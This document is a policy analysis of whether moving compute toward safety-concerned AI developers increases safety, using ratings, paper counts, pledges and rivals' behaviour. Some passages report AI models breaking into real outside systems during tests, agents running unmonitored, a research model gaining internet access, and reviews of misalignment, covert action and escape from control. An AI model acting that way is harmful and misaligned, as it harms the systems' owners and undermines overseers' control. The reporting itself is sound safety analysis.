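Moving chips or customers to concerned developers requires identifying them first, and a company's statements about catastrophe are a poor guide. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He founded xAI the same year, and it now gets a failing grade in the most detailed public comparison of developers' safety practices.

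The case for shifting compute and market share toward safety-concerned developers assumes, among other things, that they would devote more of each extra unit of resources to safety than other developers would, and that their concern is real and will survive growth. The public evidence on both assumptions consists of ratings, publication counts, a few spending figures and the companies' promises, several of which they have since weakened.

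### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the comparison that gives xAI a failing grade. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, and sent out a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades into a score, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

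| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | D | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Companies whose leaders talk seriously about catastrophe generally score higher. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies hold the top three places. Mistral, whose leaders often play down such risks, comes last. Money alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Meta is far richer than Anthropic but scores half as high.

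The order of the top three is less informative. Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, information sharing and current harms, such as how well its models resist misuse. In existential safety, the area closest to catastrophic risk, both companies get a D+. A D on the grading scale means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. In risk assessment, the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because OpenAI tests for a wider range of dangers and works with more outside testers.

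The index also measures little of how much safety work companies do, so a policy can earn the same grade whether five people or five hundred carry it out. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that it can't assess their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Companies earn credit for openness, including for answering the institute's survey, so a secretive company that did excellent safety work would score badly. For deciding which developers should gain compute and market share, the index is better at ruling companies out than at choosing between the leaders.

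### Papers, staff and money

Counts of safety papers come closer to measuring output. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled a list of company publications that could plausibly help avert extreme risks, and the Future of Life Institute extended it. The list leaves out the documents that companies publish alongside new models.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
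|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published the most safety papers, although it was much smaller than Google or Meta throughout. In 2025 it published 20 papers and OpenAI published nine. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each company's computing power at the end of that year, Anthropic published about 17 papers per million top-end chips and OpenAI about five. This is probably the best public evidence that a developer's concern affects what it provides.

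A count of published papers is still weak evidence, because a paper that changes how every company trains its models counts the same as one that nobody uses. The count also can't include research that a company keeps to itself, or the daily work of testing and monitoring models. A company that presents itself as careful also has more reason than most to publish.

The totals also show the difference between how much safety work a company does and what share of its resources it uses for that work. Google DeepMind published almost as many safety papers as Anthropic, very likely using a smaller share of Google's resources. Its 40 papers are no less useful for that. A large, fairly unconcerned company can therefore contribute more in total than a small, devoted one. But the effect of shifting resources depends on what each company would do with more of them, so the developer that does the most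 for safety now may be the wrong one to support.

Safety staff numbers might help with the comparison, but the companies rarely give them. The institute's survey asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI listed teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, which was "10+".

Spending figures are almost as scarce. The largest the index reports comes from the foundation that controls OpenAI, which has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. That is part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", and the foundation hasn't said how much of the first billion will go to each. OpenAI has also pledged $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and Google DeepMind gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic pays for a fellowship programme and usually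 offers outside researchers $1,000 of free access to its models.

The main public figure for safety work inside the companies is still Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute, which was measured over one week. If that week was typical, and research took all of the roughly $6.5 billion of compute that didn't serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's safety compute cost at most about $390 million over those six months. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, OpenAI would match Anthropic's $390 million by putting about 3 percent of its research compute into safety. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it puts in that much.

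### Access for outside testers

A developer that worries about catastrophe should want outsiders to look for dangers it has missed. By this measure, Anthropic did not stand out in the first half of 2026. One of the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "minimal external footprint" and the lack of an independent audit. OpenAI reported giving outside testers a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. But it said these tests finished only after many of its staff had started using the model, which is too late to catch a danger that arises inside the company.

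The more concerned companies did not clearly give outside evaluators more access than the less concerned ones, either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside AI companies could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

Later in the year Anthropic went further and gave METR access to its staff and internal data. Preparing for outside scrutiny has already uncovered at least one problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It found a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing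 else as serious.

This kind of openness makes companies harder to compare, because one that looks for incidents and reports them will seem more dangerous than one that does neither. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have kept quiet. In one case it disclosed, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

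### The next chip

Even audited figures for every company's safety spending would not settle the first premise, because they would show the average share of resources that goes to safety, and the premise is about the share of additional resources. Suppose a concerned developer uses 6 of its 100 units of research compute for safety. It then gains 100 more units from a rival that always puts 3 percent into safety, and raises its own safety effort to 8 units. Its safety share has fallen to 4 percent, which is still higher than its rival's. But it put only 2 of the extra units into safety, and the rival would have put in 3, so the shift lowered total safety effort.

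The share of its budget that a developer spends on safety could easily fall as it grows. A company founded by safety researchers starts with a high share, but later money may go mainly to chips and engineers for products that customers are already waiting for. Safety work may also be limited by the number of people who can do it well, in which case more chips wouldn't help much. But the share could also rise, because models need more testing and stronger security as they become more dangerous, and a developer that takes its own warnings seriously should spend accordingly.

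Nobody has published figures over time that would show which of these has happened, but the paper counts give a hint. Anthropic published 7 safety papers in 2023 and 20 in 2025, so its safety research grew with the company for a while. In the first five months of 2026 it published 8, a rate of about 19 a year, even though it spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than it appears to have spent in all of 2025. OpenAI's count fell from 12 papers in 2024 to 9 in 2025, while its computing power quadrupled in 2025.

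These comparisons may be unfair to both companies because the number of papers depends on staff, and staff numbers grow more slowly than compute. Publication also lags behind research, and the institute took over the list from Stein-Perlman partway through 2025, which might have affected the count. Still, the figures suggest that a concerned developer's published safety research doesn't keep pace with its compute.

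Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work in late 2026 is some evidence that developers that profess concern do provide more safety. It's one of the few known cases in which a large developer moved substantial resources from capabilities to safety. But the company was reassigning existing staff, so the transfer doesn't show how it would use the next hundred people it hires.

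### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the most specific promise of any frontier developer about how much it would devote to safety. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

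Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for compute. *Fortune* reported that month that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. That August, Altman described the original pledge as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This differed from the original pledge because safety efforts could include work such as filtering harmful requests in existing products. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check either version.

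Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the promised compute would have become a much smaller share of the company's total. The 20 percent applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Its computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so by the end of 2025 the promised amount would have been at most about 1.25 percent of the total, unless the promise also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Anyone seeking such a promise from a growing developer should ask for a share of future compute and an outside check on how the company counts it.

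### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and did not make it conditional on what other developers did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with one under which whether it would consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors are doing. One of the index's reviewers thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it. The new policy lists some of its strictest controls, such as compartmentalising access within a company, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

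Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on. The argument has some force, because in several models of AI races, a leader that slows down alone lowers the risk only modestly, and some rivals catch up. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the commitment. Much of the commitment's value lay in the promise to stop even when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment as its models were approaching the capabilities that might have triggered it.

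Anthropic has since shown that it is willing to slow down a little without being obliged to. It delayed pretraining by six weeks, nine months after it dropped the commitment, and no competitor had agreed to do the same. But outsiders can't plan around voluntary restraint as they could around a binding promise.

The other leading developers changed their policies in a similar direction. The index reports that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system has started to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its current framework. That may well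 be true, but it is a smaller achievement now that the framework requires less.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long assessments of the danger from its own models and lets METR criticise them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 assessment did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

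In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's next assessment in a report for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

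Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model did have such a flaw, the report claims only that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The safety case therefore relies on the limits of current models and on a judgement about their character, and models become less limited with each new generation.

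This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much greater access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the threshold the company uses as an early warning that AI is speeding up AI research.

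Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A developer that cared only about appearances would probably not have invited the review, let alone allowed METR to publish it. The reviews are therefore evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere. They are also evidence that its efforts have not yet produced safeguards that reviewers trust to hold against more capable models. Premise 5 requires only that the concern be sincere, but the shift cannot be relied on to prevent a catastrophe unless the safeguards also work.

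### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

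The signatories included Judea Pearl, an AI pioneer; Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as an extreme danger; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) remarks in *'Not a safe AI company'* that these people rarely agree about AI. Not all the signatories were disinterested, since Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

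The centre charged that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety laws. Anthropic did drop the commitment. The index partly supports the charge about self-improving AI, since several of its reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards it. It gives less support to the lobbying charge. The institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public policy positions into line with their stated commitments, but its main recommendations to Anthropic don't include this.

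Anthropic argues for a Race to the Top, which Amodei defended 12 days later in his essay on pacing. The company also made disclosures to investors about AI-driven research, as one would expect if it believes its own warnings, although that belief would make its decision to go ahead harder to defend.

Max Tegmark signed the statement and chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, because the statement is about whether Anthropic is safe and the ranking compares it with other companies. Advocates of the shift can accept that Anthropic is unsafe and still want it to have chips that would otherwise go to xAI. Whether Anthropic is safe in absolute terms matters more when the resources are new to the industry, as most of the $81 billion Anthropic raised the next day probably was. If investors bought shares because they believed the company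 was safe, its reputation helped expand frontier AI as a whole.

### Do investors and competitors make every developer alike?

Many critics of the shift accept that the founders of concerned companies are sincere but argue that this makes no difference, because competition determines what an AI company does once it is large. Building frontier models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, which has to come from customers or investors. Customers mostly want capable models, and investors mostly want growth. On this view, a company that spends much more than its rivals on safety work with no commercial value will have less to spend on capability, fall behind, and find it harder to raise more money. It must then copy its rivals or leave the frontier.

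Four leading developers have weakened their commitments to pause, as this argument predicts. The argument fits less well with the large differences in safety research, since Meta and xAI face the same competition as Anthropic but have published far less of it.

The likely reason is that a pause sets a company back much more than a safety team does. Suppose a developer's research compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model. If it sets aside 6 percent for safety, it reaches any given amount of compute for capability research about 16 days later than with no safety work. Setting aside 3 percent delays it by about eight days. So a developer can set aside twice its rival's share, 6 percent instead of 3, and lose only about a week, which is unlikely to hurt its competitive position much. Setting aside 20 percent would delay it by nearly two months, a large part of the lead that an American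 developer typically has, and a three-month pause would delay it by the full three months.

If that is right, concerned developers under competitive pressure can still differ from others in ways that take few resources, such as publishing more research and accepting more outside scrutiny. They have much less room for the resource-intensive measures that might matter most as systems become more dangerous. Premise 1 could then be true even if the difference between developers remains only a few percent of research compute.

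Companies sometimes accept larger costs. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its models, because it worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That decision is better evidence of principle than any published policy because it cost the company money. But it concerned how a customer would use existing models, not whether to build more dangerous ones.

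### Can a company tie its own hands?

Anthropic's founders expected pressure from investors and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to resist it. The trust's five members have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic, and can appoint and remove a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In principle, the directors appointed by the trust could accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and shareholders who disliked this could not simply vote them out.

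The arrangement has limits. A large enough majority of shareholders can change it, though the required majority rises as the trust's powers grow. Directors can replace a chief executive more easily than they can remove the company's need for money to buy compute. A trust can also protect a company's purpose from shareholders, but it doesn't necessarily protect particular promises from the company's own leaders. The trust was in place in February 2026 and did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The trustees may have thought the change was sensible, but in that case they share the reasoning that critics object to.

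OpenAI's history gives more reason for doubt. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't keep him out without losing most of the staff. Anthropic's trustees might have more support from staff in a dispute about safety, because many employees joined out of concern for it. But those employees also own shares that are now worth a great deal, which might weaken that support.

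Formal protections can still help when someone outside the company can enforce them. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control. Critics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and the company gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. xAI had no comparable restraint. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly ended that status 13 months later. For about a year afterwards, it continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation.

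## What did rivals do as Anthropic grew?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. This growth is the closest thing there is to a real case of the shift, though it wasn't designed as an experiment. If rivals cut their safety work or race harder when a safety-concerned developer grows, there should be some sign of it by now.

### How big was the shift?

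Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last two columns below compare the three developers only with one another.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times | 38% | 39% |
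| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times | 41% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times | 21% | 26% |

If Anthropic's share had stayed at its 2024 level, it would have had about 930,000 chips at the end of 2025. So roughly a quarter of its growth was a gain in share, and the rest kept its share from falling. Google DeepMind lost share, but OpenAI didn't.

Even that modest gain is uncertain. The 2025 figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI gave investors an estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity. Epoch AI calls its own method for dividing up Google's chips in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess". If DeepMind had 214,000 chips at the end of 2024, the bottom of the estimated range, Anthropic's share rose only from 25.9 to 26.4 percent.

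Anthropic's spending on compute also appears to have risen relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent 37 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2024 and 42 percent as much in 2025. That percentage probably rose again in 2026. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be nearly $29 billion, or 57 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend. But Anthropic paid high prices for short-term rentals, so its share of the chips probably rose by less than its share of the spending.

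Revenue shifted much more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in November. So Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from less than a third to more than 60 percent.

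Differences in accounting exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts the full price of Claude as revenue when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells it, whereas OpenAI has received nothing since April 2026 from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies brought in 20 to 25 percent of what Anthropic earned from running its models for customers in 2025. Leaving out 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the latest quarter would lower its share to about 56 percent.

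Nearly all of Anthropic's growth came from new spending. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose from about $5 billion to $27 billion in a year. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled even as it lost market share to Anthropic, so it did not have less money to spend on safety or anything else.

AI developers can easily lose a lead among business customers. Ramp, which issues company credit cards, tracks what its American customers buy. *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI on this measure in May 2026, by 41 percent to 39, and that companies readily switch models for better performance or lower prices. By August OpenAI was catching up again, according to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

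The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses were paying for AI by September. The market may now be growing more slowly. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 percent in October, a rate of about 22 percent a year. If growth stays that slow, developers will more often win customers from each other, and the next two years could be a better test of the shift than the last two.

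Anthropic gained mainly on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which rank just below it in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Advocates of the shift would rather it had gained on developers near the bottom. The clearest example of such a gain is that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, a company with a failing grade, rents some of its chips to Anthropic.

### Three predictions

Rivals might respond in three ways, based on the models in earlier sections. Under *crowding out*, they do less safety work because Anthropic is doing more. Under *imitation*, they copy its safety practices, as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts. Under *racing*, they speed up because they are afraid of losing, and safety suffers.

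Crowding out and racing would both reduce safety work, but they would reduce different kinds. A company that free-rides on others' safety work would cut work whose benefits everybody shares, such as published research, and would have no special reason to hurry. A racing company would instead cut whatever delays a release, such as testing, and spend more on capability.

### Did rivals leave safety work to Anthropic?

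The best support for crowding out comes from counts of safety papers. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's count rose by nine, while the combined count for OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by five, from 23 to 18. Under full neutrality, it would have fallen by nine. But in the first five months of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than ever, the two rivals published 12 papers, an annual rate of about 29, which is higher than their 2024 count. If they had been free-riding, their count would have kept falling. The numbers are so small that the timing of a few papers could explain either change.

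OpenAI has also closed several teams that worked on safety, including its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and a small mission alignment team in February 2026. Nobody seems to have argued that OpenAI could drop the work because Anthropic was doing it. A company is unlikely to admit to free-riding, but staff who leave in frustration, as Leike did, have little reason to keep quiet about it. Anthropic was also still small in 2024, when OpenAI closed the first two teams.

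### Did they copy Anthropic?

Frontier safety frameworks are the main evidence that rivals imitated Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025. The documents have much the same structure. A company names some dangerous capabilities in advance, says how it will test for them, and describes the safeguards it will add if a model has them.

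The others may not have been copying Anthropic, though. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea and promoted it across the industry. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Still, Anthropic had shown that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, which probably made it easier for governments to ask others to do the same.

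Developers have also put some of these promises into practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May and OpenAI in July. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had committed to such safeguards in 2023, and its models were reaching the same level of capability anyway.

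Anthropic's size explains little of the spread of these frameworks. Most of the leading developers had one by early 2025, and Anthropic's revenue for the first half of that year was $1.16 billion, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That is 7 percent of its revenue in the same months of 2026. If rivals were willing to copy a company that small, its influence didn't depend on a large market share. That spread is therefore a better argument for having founded Anthropic than for giving it more chips. It also supports Mowshowitz's point that a company can set an example from second place.

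### Permission to relax

Developers have copied exceptions as well as commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its policy, allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

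OpenAI's version followed in April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

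These clauses work in the opposite direction to crowding out, because they let a company relax its safeguards when others do less, not when others do more. Anthropic's growth could not trigger them as long as Anthropic kept its own safeguards in place, but a release by a careless developer could. Taking compute away from careless developers would therefore make OpenAI and Google less likely to use the clauses, but only if it pushed every careless developer out of the frontier, since a release by any that remained could still trigger them.

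### Did they race harder?

The strongest evidence of racing is that OpenAI's spending grew faster as Anthropic caught up. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to roughly tripling it in 2026.

Meta is a better example of a trailing developer speeding up. In 2025, after a disappointing model release, it spent about $15 billion on a deal to hire the head of Scale AI, a data company, and recruited heavily from its rivals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its new AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

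Anthropic is hard to blame for much of this. Meta was behind OpenAI and Google too. Epoch AI notes that Google's leaders already saw ChatGPT as an existential threat to their search business in 2023, when Anthropic was a minor competitor. These companies were racing well before a safety-concerned developer took any noticeable share from them, and they would probably have kept racing if Anthropic had stayed small.

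Some rivals also spent less time on testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, down from months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Both cases look like racing, but they came before most of Anthropic's growth. The sudden success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 is at least as likely a cause.

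In 2026 rivals may have responded to Anthropic with lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' cheaper models may have forced Anthropic to make them. None of the three predictions covers a price war, but one could still affect safety by leaving every company with less money for work that customers don't pay for.

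### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026, which a company that cared only about winning would have avoided. In August, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes its new safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. It has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

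These changes probably did not result from imitation. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in its own research, more than two months before Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. If either company imitated the other, it was more likely Anthropic. Safety cases are older than both companies and come from industries such as nuclear power.

The pauses are better evidence that a leading developer will stop briefly after a scare, even while a rival is growing quickly. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a delay long enough to make it lose its position.

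### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

If the audits work, they will matter most at xAI and Meta, which have the most room to improve. Improvements there are especially valuable if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. But this was a White House initiative, so xAI's signature doesn't show that Anthropic's example impressed the company. DeepSeek and Mistral, the two developers at the bottom of the safety index, did not sign.

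In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, without limiting speed, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving first. Nothing suggests that the accord will bring any company close to 25 percent. The accord also leaves out a limit on speed, which Anthropic says needs collective action. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its share offering as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

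### When the government moved Anthropic's customers

Anthropic mostly won customers by having good models, and good models also put pressure on rivals. A cleaner test of how market share affects rivals would be an event that moved customers for some other reason. The US government caused two such events in 2026, and Anthropic lost customers in both.

In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of Defense designated it a supply-chain risk. By June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). This moved business away from a safety-concerned developer, and it is the clearest case of a large customer leaving a developer because of the limits it set.

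OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, which suggests that some consumers took Anthropic's side. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI amended it to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI had moved towards Anthropic's position under public pressure, much as the Race to the Top predicts, but on surveillance, which is only distantly related to catastrophic risk.

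The second event was the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most capable models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. They were unavailable from June 12 until July 1.

Any effect on revenue is hard to see. Nearly all of those days fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, when losses from customers who left in June would have shown up. OpenAI was also gaining business customers by August. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to unpopular new models, customers' concerns about how Anthropic retains data from Fable, and an impressive competing model from OpenAI. Anthropic warned in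 its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February measures, but gave no figure.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a less concerned developer is less tempted to cut safety when its chances improve. If the withdrawal sent customers to OpenAI, the company's two pauses over the next three months fit that prediction. But one of OpenAI's AI systems also got onto the internet, so the events don't clearly confirm it.

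### Was Anthropic the cause?

New laws changed what companies had to do during the same period. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A framework published since then may show only that the company is obeying the law.

Rising capability makes the effect of Anthropic's growth on rivals even harder to isolate. More capable models brought Anthropic its customers, but they also brought the whole industry to the thresholds at which companies had promised extra safeguards, and made incidents like OpenAI's more likely. Rivals would probably have added some safeguards in 2025 and 2026 even if Anthropic had never existed.

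Anthropic's growth affected every frontier developer, so the next best comparison is between rivals that compete with it more and less directly. OpenAI was heavily exposed because it earns more than half its revenue from businesses, while Meta, which earns its money from advertising, was much less exposed. Both spent heavily to speed up, and only OpenAI paused. This is not what we would expect if Anthropic's growth were driving the race, because OpenAI should then have sped up much more than Meta.

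Imitation best describes how rivals behaved, at least on measures that don't slow a company down much, such as publishing a framework or adding safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for these, but there is very little evidence that its growth in 2025 and 2026 added to its influence. Racing describes how rivals spent their money, though most of the pressure to race came from sources other than Anthropic. There is little evidence of crowding out beyond a one-year dip in the number of papers. The weakness of that evidence mildly supports premise 2, that rivals don't cut their safety effort in response. But the premise is about a shift that takes resources away from rivals, and in these two years almost every rival had more compute and money than ever before.
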